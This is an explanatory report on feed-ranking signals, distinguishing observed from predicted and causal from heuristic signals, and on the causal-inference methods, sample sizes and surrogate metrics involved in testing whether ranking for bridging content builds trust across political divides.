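# Observed and Predicted, Causal and Heuristic Signals in Feed Ranking, and Whether Optimising Them Produces Bridging Content

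## Ranking signals, objectives and bridging: the terms

A feed ranking system is software that selects and orders the posts a social media user sees. Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok all use one. For each post it might show, the system computes a score from signals, which are numbers meant to indicate how good it would be to show that user the post. Most signals in use are estimates of engagement, which is behaviour a platform can record, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks and viewing time.

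Critics say this arrangement rewards divisive posts, because people react to them. One proposed remedy is to add signals that favour bridging, which means increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides. Much then depends on what kind of number a "bridging signal" is. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) draws two useful distinctions. A signal is observed if someone already has the information, and predicted if no one does yet. It is causal if people know that showing the post brings about the effect they want, and heuristic if they only think so.

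### From a pile of posts to a sorted list

Platforms keep their ranking systems mostly private, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual four-stage design, pieced together from company blogs, engineers' papers, journalism and leaked documents. Moderation filters remove posts that break the law or the platform's rules. Candidate generation cuts the remainder, potentially millions of items, to about 500 that the user might care about. It has to use little computation per item because there are so many. Ranking scores each candidate and sorts the list. Re-ranking then adjusts the order slightly so that, for example, the user does not see the same political story ten times in a row.

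The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the same four stages, starting with a pool of up to billions of items. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026) describes a similar process, in which a lightweight model picks roughly 500 posts and the full system then scores them.

Ranking comes after candidate generation, so a ranking signal can only reorder the posts that stage has let through. If none of the 500 candidates is a bridging post, no weight on bridging will put one at the top. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) similarly argues that, when ranking by users' values, intervening earlier in the pipeline would do more to change what people see.

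The formula that turns signals into a score is the value model. As Thorburn and colleagues describe it, the core is a weighted sum of probabilities:

score = w₁ × Pr(like) + w₂ × Pr(comment) + w₃ × Pr(share) + …

Each Pr is the probability that this user will take that action if shown the post, as estimated by a machine-learning model trained on past behaviour. Each w is a weight that someone at the company, or another algorithm, has chosen.

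The weights can change which post ranks first, as an invented example shows. Suppose a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10. Post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. Post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 and ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like A. If the score also includes a penalty of 20 for the chance that the user hides the post, and that chance is 0.1% for A and 1% for B, then A scores 0.28 and B scores 0.25, so A ranks first even though the like and comment predictions are unchanged.

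Real platforms use negative weights of this kind, for instance when someone asks to see fewer such posts. According to Thorburn and colleagues, Facebook also personalises its weights to each user, while Google and LinkedIn have let an algorithm choose weights that serve an overriding aim, such as keeping users. They add that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Platforms also include terms that push down items that look like low-quality news or ad farms. X has published the code for its sum, including the weights. A plain sum is easy to inspect but a bit crude, because it cannot express a rule like "replies count for more when they are civil" unless someone builds civil replies as a separate signal.

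Meta's page uses "signals" for the raw inputs to the company's predictions, such as the number of comments on a post or how often you have scrolled quickly past the same friend's posts in the last seven days. Those inputs feed a prediction, such as how likely you are to scroll past this post, and the prediction feeds the score. Ovadya and Thorburn took the word from the platforms and cite an earlier version of the same page, but they call the prediction the signal and the inputs data. From here on, this report follows their usage, in which a signal is a number that enters the value model.

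### Signals rank posts, metrics judge systems

A metric, like a signal, is a number, but companies use it to evaluate a whole ranking system, or a proposed change to it, rather than to rank single posts. They usually do this with an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the changed system and the others do not. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022) gives the example of YouTube, which moved its core metric from video views to watch time in 2012. Both metrics measure engagement, but the switch changed the kind of ranking system the engineers built and encouraged people to make longer videos.

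The same quantity can be used both to rank posts and as a metric. A classifier that detects dehumanising language can lower a post's score, and a count of how much dehumanising language the average user saw last week can serve as a metric. Ovadya and Thorburn further divide metrics into relation metrics, which capture how well groups get on at one moment, and bridging metrics, which capture whether a system is associated with those relations getting better or worse. They compare bridging metrics to a derivative with respect to time.

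The term "optimising" is ambiguous because it can refer to a process at any of four levels. Designers choose what to predict and how to weight it. Training tunes the models for accuracy. The value model selects the highest-scoring posts. Users and creators adjust their behaviour to whatever gets attention.

The claim that optimising a signal "produces" bridging content may mean that the system finds more of the bridging posts that already exist, or that people start writing more of them because the ranking now favours them. Ovadya thinks the effect of ranking on what people make may matter more than its effect on what they read. Ovadya and Thorburn list the strength of this incentive to create as an open question and call it the "value model elasticity of bridging". An experiment that reorders the feeds of a few thousand people can test the selection claim but can hardly test the incentive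 claim, because creators have no reason to change what they write for so small an audience.

### What counts as bridging

Ovadya and Thorburn define the bridging goal as an increase in mutual understanding and trust across divides, which creates space for "productive conflict, deliberation, or cooperation". A system is bridging to the extent that its choices about what to show cause progress towards that goal. Bridging is therefore a property of the system and a matter of degree. They point out that the same recommender could be significantly bridging or extremely polarising depending on the value of a single weight.

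The definition is causal, so a friendly tone about the other party does not by itself make a post bridging. If the post leaves readers with no more trust than they had before, showing it achieves no bridging.

People tend to mistake bridging for two other things, the first of which is consensus. Bridging does not require anybody to move to the centre, and conflict can continue, though the hope is that it improves. For example, a person might learn that the other side's views are less extreme than they had supposed, without changing their own opinions.

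Bridging is also different from exposure to the other side, since a feed full of political opponents' posts can leave users angrier. The systems Ovadya has in mind look for content that diverse audiences receive well, and he is explicit that they do not push opposing content at people to change them.

A common measure of success is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks people to rate each of the country's two largest parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between the two ratings measures affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other political side. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used this gap as part of their main outcome when they tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X.

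The thermometer is inexpensive and widely used, but a smaller gap meets only part of the definition. Ovadya and Thorburn cite Stanford's Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a large study of ways to improve Americans' democratic attitudes, in which one intervention lowered animosity between partisans but raised support for partisan violence. Whether that counts as bridging depends on how much weight each outcome gets, and that is a judgment the data cannot settle. Bridging may also be too neutral a goal, since a post could bring people on the left and right together by appealing to a prejudice they share against a minority.

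### Observed or predicted, causal or heuristic

In section 4 of *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn call signals observed or predicted "depending on whether the information they represent is already known". They call a signal causal when giving attention to an item "is known to causally contribute to bridging", and heuristic when people only think it does. The published version keeps the draft's wording. The main text has little more on these terms, but the footnotes are more informative.

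According to one footnote, predicted signals enter the value model and so help decide what people see, while observed signals arrive after the fact and can be used for monitoring or to train the predictive models. But some systems also rank directly on observed signals, and elsewhere the paper allows for this by including any signal whose value is "predictable or known". For example, X's Community Notes, where users add context to misleading posts, decides which notes to display using ratings that contributors have already given. Observed signals cannot be used to score a post that nobody has reacted to yet, which is a serious handicap in a fast-moving feed.

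Ovadya and Thorburn say in another footnote that they expect most signals to be heuristic in practice, because inferring the causal effect of every item is impractical at the scale of a platform. They note that researchers have inferred such effects in small settings, and cite the Stanford study.

As written, "causal" refers only to bridging. The term is more useful if it covers any outcome a designer wants, such as less animosity, better-informed users or more time on the app. The two distinctions, observed or predicted and causal or heuristic, then give four combinations.

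| | Heuristic | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| **Observed** | Ratings that members of opposed groups have already given to a post | The effect of a message on feelings towards the other party, as measured in an experiment |
| **Predicted** | The probability that this user will reply to a post | A model's estimate of that effect for messages nobody has tested |

Whether a signal is observed or predicted is independent of whether it is causal or heuristic. The top and bottom rows differ in when the information becomes available. A platform could predict replies perfectly and still not know whether those replies leave anyone with more trust in the other side, because Pr(reply) doesn't distinguish a furious reply from a thoughtful one. Better machine learning makes the prediction more accurate but doesn't move the signal from the heuristic column to the causal one.

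Heuristic signals are easy to mistake for causal predictions, partly because of how people describe ranking systems. In Ovadya and Thorburn's general model, the system predicts how each choice would "change the state of the world", which sounds causal, but they add that heuristics often stand in for such predictions. Current feeds rely mostly on heuristics.

Whether a signal is causal or heuristic depends on the outcome wanted. The predicted probability of a reply is close to causal if the goal is replies, because users rarely reply to posts that the feed has not shown them. The same prediction is a heuristic, and perhaps a poor one, if the goal is bridging.

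A signal can also move between the heuristic and causal columns without a change to the code, because "known" and "thought" describe the state of the evidence. Approval from both sides is currently a heuristic for bridging. If good experiments showed that seeing posts with that approval raises trust, it could reasonably be classed as causal, at least for posts and audiences like those tested.

Few signals are both observed and causal, and the measured effects are small. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), a meta-analysis of 77 treatments, reports an average shift in partisan animosity of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which disappeared within two weeks. Such effects are also averages over study participants, so applying one to a new user next month already involves some prediction.

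### Three families of bridging signal

Ovadya and Thorburn group candidate bridging signals by the data they use: interaction patterns, survey answers, and the content of posts.

They call the interaction patterns motifs and describe three. The best known is diverse approval, which is approval of an item by people who usually disagree with one another. The reasoning is that such approval tends to go with accuracy and good faith, and that it makes onlookers think again ("if someone like that disagrees with me, maybe I had better rethink"). Someone who reacts warmly to a post counts as approving of it even if they still think the author is wrong.

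Diverse approval also differs from majority approval. On a platform with 80 Greens and 20 Blues, one post might get likes from 72 Greens and no Blues, for 72% approval overall. Another might get likes from 32 Greens and 8 Blues, which is 40% overall and 40% within each group. The first post ranks higher by total likes, but the second ranks higher by diverse approval because it has support in both groups. To compute diverse approval, a system needs some representation of who usually disagrees with whom, which Ovadya and Thorburn call a relation model. This could be a network of who follows whom, or a map that places people with similar voting or liking habits close together. Many recommenders already have something like such a map. Identifying the divides that matter is harder, since some groups, such as librarians and anglers, may like quite different posts without there being any conflict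 to bridge.

The known weakness of diverse approval is that a system could raise it by showing more animal videos, which people across parties like, without helping to bridge political divides. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it becomes a target.

Response bimodality is the extent to which reactions to an item cluster at two extremes. If the ratings form a U shape, the item divides its audience, and a ranking system can favour items without this pattern. One line of research trained a classifier to recognise polarised rating histograms from examples that human experts had labelled. Such a method can work from the ratings alone, without a model of who belongs to which group, but it cannot distinguish a political split from a difference in taste over food.

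Exposure diversity is the idea that bridging happens when people see items from sources they do not normally see. It is the most intuitive of the motifs, but Ovadya and Thorburn trust it least. They cite work that failed to find the algorithmic "filter bubbles" it is supposed to cure, and evidence that showing people posts from the other side indiscriminately may make relations worse. The latter evidence comes from a field experiment on Twitter, reported in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). Republicans who spent a month following an account that relayed liberal messages became more conservative, while the shift among Democrats was small and not statistically significant.

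The doubt is fair, but the evidence is more mixed than that one result suggests. In a field experiment on Facebook, *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) found that news from the other side reduced negative attitudes towards the opposing party, with no sign that it changed political opinions. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes the two experiments as conflicting and notes that the Facebook study used news outlets as its treatment. The two results can both be true, because the Twitter study measured people's positions on issues, while the encouraging Facebook result is about their feelings towards the other party. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found that even very slanted news produced few "boomerang" effects, in which contrary material hardens people's views.

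Exposure to the other side probably has no consistent effect. The result depends on what people see and on which outcome the researcher cares about. That is reason enough not to rank on exposure alone. If a platform did so and then judged itself by how varied its users' feeds had become, it would record a success even if trust had fallen.

Survey answers are a more direct measure, because the platform can ask people what it wants to know. Surveys annoy people, but nobody has to answer one about every post, because a model can learn from a sparse set of answers and predict the rest. This turns an observed signal into a predicted one. Ovadya and Thorburn describe a proposal by Jonathan Stray to put the feeling thermometer inside the platform and link each answer to the items the person saw shortly before. Items that tend to precede warmer answers would then count as bridging. The link isn't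 quite causal, because people who see different posts already differ from one another. It remains a heuristic unless the platform randomises some of what it shows.

Content classifiers analyse the text of posts and replies. They can estimate how contemptuous or dehumanising a text is, or detect subtler signs, such as blaming a whole group or a reply thread full of "you people". They can also detect good qualities. One of the algorithms that Stray and colleagues tested reorders posts by the average of their Perspective API scores for attributes such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Perspective API is a text-rating tool from Google's Jigsaw unit.

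Classifiers have the practical advantage of scoring a post as soon as it appears, but they must be able to process its language. Ovadya warned in 2022 that the places where ranking does the most harm are often those whose languages software handles worst. Interaction patterns avoid that problem because likes can be counted in any language, although what a like means may vary from place to place.

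The families can mix. Another algorithm in the same trial uses a language model to predict whether both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find a post "valuable, interesting, and engaging", and replaces other political posts with those that pass. This is still a diverse approval signal, but it is predicted from the post's content rather than observed in people's reactions. It can therefore be used on brand-new posts, but it is just as heuristic as the observed version.

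## Theory: what makes a signal causal, and how an effect is estimated

To establish that a signal is causal, someone has to compare what happens when a user sees the post with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians describe this comparison in terms of potential outcomes. Take one user, one post and one outcome Y, such as the user's thermometer rating of the other party next week. Then

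effect of showing the post = Y(shown) − Y(not shown)

Both terms refer to the same user in the same week, so only one can be observed. If the feed shows the post, nobody can find out what the user would have answered without it. Researchers can't fill in the missing term for one person, but they can often estimate its average across many people.

When a feed doesn't show a post, it shows another in its place, so the post's effect depends on what would replace it. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Tong and colleagues at Netflix (2026) define an item's contribution as the value Netflix would lose if it removed the item and the recommender filled the slot with its next-best alternative. Suppose a post warms readers by 1 degree compared with an empty slot, and its replacement would warm them by 0.8. Showing the post is then worth 0.2 degrees. The same post would be worth more in a feed full of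 insults, so a measured effect can go out of date even if the post and its readers stay the same.

### A toy case

People in both parties like post 1, but the people who see it already feel fairly warm towards the other side, rating it at 60 degrees both before and after they see the post. Post 2 reaches colder people, whose ratings rise from 40 to 41 degrees. If nobody's feelings would have changed without the posts, these before-and-after differences are the posts' effects.

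A signal based on the average warmth of a post's viewers ranks post 1 first, by 60 to 41. A signal based on cross-party likes probably does the same. A causal signal ranks post 2 first, because post 2 has an effect of 1 degree and post 1 has none.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers doesn't help. Suppose the non-viewers of each post average 50 degrees. The comparison then mixes two quantities:

viewers' average − non-viewers' average = effect on viewers + difference that existed anyway

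For post 1 this is 10 = 0 + 10, and for post 2 it is −9 = 1 − 10, so post 2 looks harmful even though it is the useful one, and post 1 looks excellent. More data would only make the estimates of 10 and −9 more precise. Averaging over the people who liked a post, instead of everyone who saw it, also leaves out anyone the post annoyed.

The example is contrived to give this result. In a real feed, the posts with the most cross-party likes might also do the most good. The example shows only that we can't tell from the likes whether they do.

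### Why the log misleads

Platforms have enormous logs of who saw what and how they reacted. But the old ranking system determined who saw each post, and it selected users it predicted would react. This is confounding, which means that something affects both whether a user sees the post and the user's outcome. Guo and colleagues complain that raw views and clicks mix up the quality of an item with the behaviour of the model that placed it. A good title can get a low click rate because a newer model puts it in a poor position.

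Comparing identical posts is one way to check how unevenly feeds distribute attention. Bluesky is a social network where anyone can publish a feed algorithm for others to use. Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, recorded the top 50 posts of public Bluesky feeds about every ten minutes and looked for posts by different authors with exactly the same text. They found 64,853 sets of such posts competing for the same feed at the same moment and at nearly the same age. In 33% of the sets, one copy was in the top 50 and another was not. In 6.8%, one copy was in the top ten and another was not in the top 50.

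The gap was associated with the author's record on that feed. When a newcomer posted the same text as an author whose posts the feed had returned before, the newcomer's copy ranked better only 16% of the time. Even newcomers with more followers than the other author ranked worse in 74% of these comparisons. Most of the texts were headlines, fan hashtags and greetings, and the algorithms are mostly black boxes, so the data don't establish that an author's record causes the gap. Wang and Singhal also measured placement, not what users did. But a post that nobody sees gets no likes, so a signal built from total likes could rate one of two identical texts far above the other.

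Position also affects what people choose, even when they can already see the post. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of ten posts from the site's page of popular posts and had them pick between one and three to read more about. The researchers rotated the same ten posts through the ten places, which changed each post's rank but largely preserved its neighbours. At ranks 6 to 10, a post's odds of selection (the chance that someone picks it divided by the chance that they don't) were about 40% lower than at rank 1. The top place took 13.3% of all selections and the tenth place 9.0%, compared with an equal share of 10%.

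Only 4.6% of participants named position as a reason for their choices, so asking users whether rank affects them is not much use. But rank made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people judged a post to be. This is mildly encouraging for ranking on survey ratings, which may depend less on placement than clicks do.

The gap looks much larger in a live feed. Paper Skygest is a Bluesky feed that shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows. Greenwood and Garg (2026), who built it, found in *Paper Skygest* that users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never got higher than fifth. The feed runs in reverse chronological order, so the gap doesn't come from an algorithm that puts the most likeable posts on top. But nobody randomised the order, and Greenwood and Garg note that someone might open the feed to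 react to a paper a friend has just posted, which would then be near the top.

In the Reddit experiment, being in fifth place lowered a post's odds by only about a quarter. Part of the difference may be that participants had a short page and were told to choose something, whereas people scrolling a real feed can leave after two posts. The friend-posting explanation could also account for some of it. I trust the Reddit figure more as a causal estimate, and the Bluesky figure more as a description of what a platform will find in its log.

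A post's like count can also influence how many more likes it gets. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly altered the ratings readers saw on comments on a news-aggregation site. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. Raising the displayed rating made readers 32% more likely to give a positive rating themselves and increased final ratings by 25% on average. When the displayed rating was lowered, readers tended to correct it.

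Chan and colleagues hid the vote and comment counts from some participants and found no significant effect on what people picked. They estimated 14% higher odds with the counts visible, but the interval ran from 23% lower to 63% higher, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Every post on a page of popular posts also has a high count already, and choosing something to read is different from voting on it, so the two results don't really conflict.

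Whether other people can see who liked a post might also matter. X hid this information in June 2024. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* (2026) analysed 153,704 posts and reports no relative rise in likes for risky ones. Like counts stayed visible, so this result is not evidence about herding.

An obvious fix for position is to estimate its effect and subtract it. Many companies use a model that adds a number for the position to a number for the item's relevance, and converts the sum into a probability:

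Pr(click) = σ(position effect + relevance)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, work out when click data can separate the effect of position from relevance. Suppose a platform always shows post A first, and its clicks fit a position effect and a relevance that add up to 2. A position effect of 2 and a relevance of 0 then fit the log as well as the reverse, and more clicks on A in first place cannot show which is right. The platform has to show A in other positions sometimes, or at least show similar posts in different positions. Hager and colleagues also find that past ranking can amplify a model's errors if the model describes user behaviour imperfectly, as every model does in practice.

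### Randomising exposure

The cleanest remedy is to let chance decide who sees the post. If a coin toss decides, the people who see it and the people who don't are alike on average, in their warmth towards the other party and in everything else. The missing term is then easy to estimate:

average effect ≈ average Y among those shown the post − average Y among those not shown it

In the toy case, the platform would show post 2 to a random half of the colder people who might see it. That half would average 41 and the other half 40.

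This works only if the researchers measure both groups in the same way. If the post makes some people so angry that they skip the survey, the remaining answers will be too positive on average. The method also assumes that showing the post to one user doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, which fails if users share it with people in the comparison group.

Another drawback of randomising is that the platform will sometimes show people posts it expects them to dislike. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a trade-off to design around, because the rule that collects the data also determines what real users see. One compromise is to randomise only a little, though many large systems don't randomise at all. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) describes recommenders that occasionally explore or shuffle the order of items, so that most items keep some chance of appearing.

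### Inverse propensity weighting

A platform that has used chance, but with unequal chances, can still recover the effect from its log. The propensity, p, is the probability that the system would show this post to this user. Inverse propensity weighting counts each person's outcome more heavily the less likely it was that they would end up in their group. A user who had a one-in-five chance of seeing the post, and saw it, stands in for five similar users. With n users in all:

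average if everyone saw it = (1/n) × sum of Y/p over users who saw it

average if nobody saw it = (1/n) × sum of Y/(1 − p) over users who did not

Suppose seeing a post has no effect on 100 warm users but raises each of 100 cold users from 40 degrees to 41. The ranking system shows the post to each warm user with probability 0.8 and to each cold user with probability 0.2.

| | Saw it | Rating | Weight | Did not see it | Rating | Weight |
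|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Warm users** | 80 | 60 | 1.25 | 20 | 60 | 5 |
| **Cold users** | 20 | 41 | 5 | 80 | 40 | 1.25 |

The plain averages are 56.2 for those who saw the post and 44 for those who didn't, which would put the effect at 12.2 degrees. The weighted averages are 50.5 and 50. Their difference, 0.5 degrees, is the true average effect, because the post does nothing for half the users and adds one degree for the other half.

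*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) gives the usual assumptions for applying this to clicks. Every item must have had some chance of appearing, clicks must reflect relevance once the item appears, and no unmeasured factor can affect both exposure and relevance. For bridging, the outcome would be a survey answer, which would have to reflect what people feel.

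The estimate assumes that no unmeasured factor affects both which posts people see and the outcome. This holds by design if the platform chose the posts at random and recorded the probabilities. If an analyst has to estimate the probabilities afterwards, any such factor missing from the log can bias the result. For example, someone who has just married into a family from the other party may follow new accounts and also feel warmer towards that party, and the platform might wrongly attribute the warmth to the posts.

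The requirement that every item had a chance fails completely when the old system used no randomness. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three items, which can appear in six orders. The old system always uses one order, and the new system would use it only 10% of the time, so the log has no information on the other 90% of what the new system would do. The standard estimator counts those orders as if they earned nothing, so it underrates the new system. Ten posts have about 3.6 million possible orders, and even a fairly random system will leave most of them untried.

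Analysts can weight each position separately, which requires less randomness but assumes that a post's neighbours don't affect how people react to it. Tanaka and colleagues instead use the randomness in users' clicks. Their method can work on a log from a system with no randomness, provided the analyst can estimate click probabilities well and an item's value after a click doesn't depend on the rest of the list. The method seems a poor fit for bridging, since a post can improve or worsen someone's opinion of the other party without being clicked.

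When p is very small, a single odd answer can dominate the result, because an answer with a p of 0.001 counts a thousand times. Guo and colleagues therefore treat any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, and divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Both steps add a little bias but greatly reduce noise.

Netflix's results show that this approach can work. It ran 11 A/B tests in which it removed rows of titles from the homepage and measured the loss of engagement. Estimates from logged data accounted for about 82% of the variation in those losses (R² = 0.82). But Netflix had a module that deliberately explores and records its probabilities, and it can record engagement for every user. A platform that wanted to estimate effects on trust might have the probabilities, but it would have only scattered survey answers.

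### Uplift modelling

An average effect doesn't tell a feed which users to show a post to. Uplift modelling predicts the difference that showing it makes for users with particular characteristics, x:

uplift(x) = average of Y(shown) − Y(not shown) among users with characteristics x

An ordinary recommender predicts only Y(shown). Suppose Ann would play an album with probability 90% if the app recommends it and 88% if it doesn't, while for Ben the figures are 30% and 5%. The ordinary recommender would recommend the album to Ann before Ben, but the recommendation adds 2 percentage points for her and 25 for him. People like Ann are called "always-takers". In bridging, an always-taker is a user who already feels warm towards the other side and will continue to, whatever the feed shows.

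The simplest way to estimate a recommendation's effect is to train one model on people who saw it and another on a random group who didn't, then subtract the second prediction from the first. Spotify already withholds recommendations from a small random share of eligible cases, so it had data for both models. But *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference between the two predicted probabilities wasn't a causal effect, because Spotify counted plays over different periods. It credited a recommendation with a play only if the play came within minutes or hours, but counted plays over two days for the withheld group.

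They settled for two thresholds. The system recommends an item only if the user is likely to play it after seeing it and unlikely to play it otherwise. In a two-week A/B test on millions of users, adding the threshold for unprompted plays cut the number of recommendations shown by 7.1%. Consumption of the recommended content changed by −0.37%, with an interval from −0.86% to +0.21%.

The test shows that Spotify could drop 7% of the original recommendations with little or no loss, which is useful, but it didn't measure whether the rest made a difference. It therefore doesn't support the conclusion by Vlontzos and colleagues that about 93% were already making a difference. They also chose the thresholds partly to reach a target reduction, so a different target would have given a different percentage.

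*From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) describes the use of uplift models in real-time video recommendation and in deciding who gets an incentive when the budget is limited. These models are harder to check than ordinary predictions because nobody can observe one person's uplift. *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (2025) describes the usual substitute for a direct check, the Qini curve. Analysts sort people by predicted uplift and check, in randomised data, whether the gap in outcomes between treated and untreated people is largest near the top of the list.

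The quality of its randomised data limits how accurate an uplift model can be. The model subtracts one noisy prediction from another, so it needs a lot of data. It also assumes that new posts and users resemble those in the experiment. This assumption is safer for albums than for political posts, because next month's political posts may be about topics nobody has raised yet.

### How many people it takes

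The size of the experiment is probably the biggest obstacle to measuring the effect of each post. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives the standard formula for the number of people in each group:

n = 2 × (z + 0.84)² × variance of Y / effect²

Here z is the threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 in the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. Since 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7, the formula simplifies to

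n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations (SDs), a standard deviation being the usual spread of a measure across people. An effect of 0.03 SD needs about 17,800 people in each group. An effect of 0.003 SD needs about 1.8 million. That is for one post.

Suppose that thermometer ratings have an SD of 25 degrees. The 5.4-degree average effect from the meta-analysis of depolarisation treatments is then about 0.22 SD, and detecting it takes about 340 people per group. Detecting the 1-degree effect of Post 2 in the toy case takes 10,000 per group. An ordinary post that someone glances at in a feed may well have an even smaller effect.

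A feed has hundreds of candidate posts to choose from. Measuring effects of 0.03 SD for 500 posts, with separate groups for each post, would take nearly 18 million survey answers, and the platform would need them while the posts were still recent. If one user in fifty answers a survey, the platform would have to send almost 900 million surveys.

If the platform ran smaller tests and ranked posts on the results, the top of the feed would be determined mostly by chance. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.045 SD. Among 500 posts with no effect, the largest estimate would typically be around 0.14 SD, several times larger than the effects the platform is looking for. An observed causal signal can therefore be a worse guide than a decent heuristic, even though each estimate is unbiased.

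Researchers can use a smaller sample if they also survey people beforehand and adjust for the earlier answers. If those answers correlate at 0.8 with the later ones, the adjustment cuts the required sample by 64%, from 17,800 to about 6,400 per group. Researchers can also test a kind of post instead of a single post, for instance by giving a random half of users a feed with more posts that both parties like. Each user then sees dozens of such posts, so the effect should be easier to detect, and one experiment covers them all.

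The second approach seems more realistic for a platform. But it yields an average for the whole category, and using that average to score a new post means predicting that the post will behave like the others. The arithmetic supports Ovadya and Thorburn's expectation that most signals will stay heuristic.

### Surrogates and the surrogate paradox

Bridging is supposed to build lasting trust, but even large experiments usually end too early to measure it. A typical platform experiment runs for between three days and three months. Companies have the same problem with their own long-term goals, such as keeping users, so they use surrogates, which are short-term measures that stand in for the long-term outcome.

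The standard justification for a surrogate is that the whole effect of the change passes through it. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that this assumption isn't testable in practice, and that leaving out part of the causal chain gives biased answers. The possible routes are easy to write down:

long-term effect = (effect on surrogate × benefit per unit of surrogate) + effect by other routes

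Suppose a new ranking rule gives each user two more posts a week that both parties like, and each post warms users by 0.1 degrees, for a gain of 0.2. But the rule does this by filling the feed with animal videos, which crowd out conversations with friends from the other party that would have warmed them by 0.5 degrees. The total effect is −0.3 degrees. This is the surrogate paradox, in which a change improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

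*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs. The paper cites a Netflix analysis of 200 A/B tests, in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft could not find any experiment where a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction.

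However, the exceptions cluster in a few areas, including changes to signals of content quality. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. After three weeks watch time was down 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the comparison group. Facebook did roughly the reverse, using fewer quality terms in the ranking formula for a random group of users. After one month they had about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active overall.

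A bridging signal is a kind of quality signal, so the general reassurance may not apply to it. A short test could easily lead a platform to reject a bridging signal that would have been beneficial later. But these cases concern long-run activity, and none shows whether trust changes in the same way. Sigerson and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time, partly because companies tend to run long experiments only for their most important changes.

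### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

Correlation across users is an unreliable way for a company to decide which short-term measures to trust as guides to a long-term outcome. People with more free time, for example, use an app more this week and are also more likely to still be using it in six months, whatever the app does. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, methods that relied on such correlations often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and sometimes got its sign wrong.

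Comparing experiments works better. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses a company's history of A/B tests to combine several short-term measures into one proxy for a long-term outcome. A measure gets a larger weight if the changes that raised it also tended to raise the long-term outcome.

Chance differences between experiment groups can also create a misleading relationship between a proxy and an outcome. If one group happens to contain more enthusiastic users, it will score higher on both, even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that a company can see this by reshuffling who was in which group. Strong relationships between measures then appear across experiments that have no true effects. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two parts and estimate the effect on the proxy in one part and on the outcome in the other, so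 that the same chance differences don't affect both estimates.

Sometimes a company can measure the outcome it cares about, but too imprecisely to use alone. Chou proposes a blend for this situation:

decision score = a × estimated effect on proxy + (1 − a) × estimated effect on outcome

The weight a lies between 0 and 1, and past experiments determine it. It is larger when the proxy has tracked the outcome well, and it shrinks towards zero as the current experiment grows, because a big enough experiment can measure the outcome directly. For bridging, the outcome might be the thermometer gap, and the proxy might be the share of replies between opponents that are civil. The estimate would then rely mainly on the replies in a small test and on the thermometer gap in a very large one.

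A proxy learned this way may not transfer to other kinds of change. Workshop participants warned against applying a surrogate from notification experiments to ranking experiments. One said a team could find that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, then break that relationship by sending everyone a notification every seven days. Civil replies could also lose their predictive value if creators learned to stage polite exchanges for the algorithm.

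A company also needs at least as many past long-run experiments as it has proxies to weigh. Sigerson and colleagues say that many organisations have too few even for outcomes like user retention, which they record automatically. To learn a proxy for trust, a platform would have to survey the same people repeatedly over months in each experiment.

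## Published code: how X adds up predicted engagement

The ranking formula that X (formerly Twitter) has published adds up predictions of what a user will do with each post. It does not estimate how showing a post affects anyone's trust. X released its code in stages during 2026, and since August anyone can look up how much weight each prediction gets.

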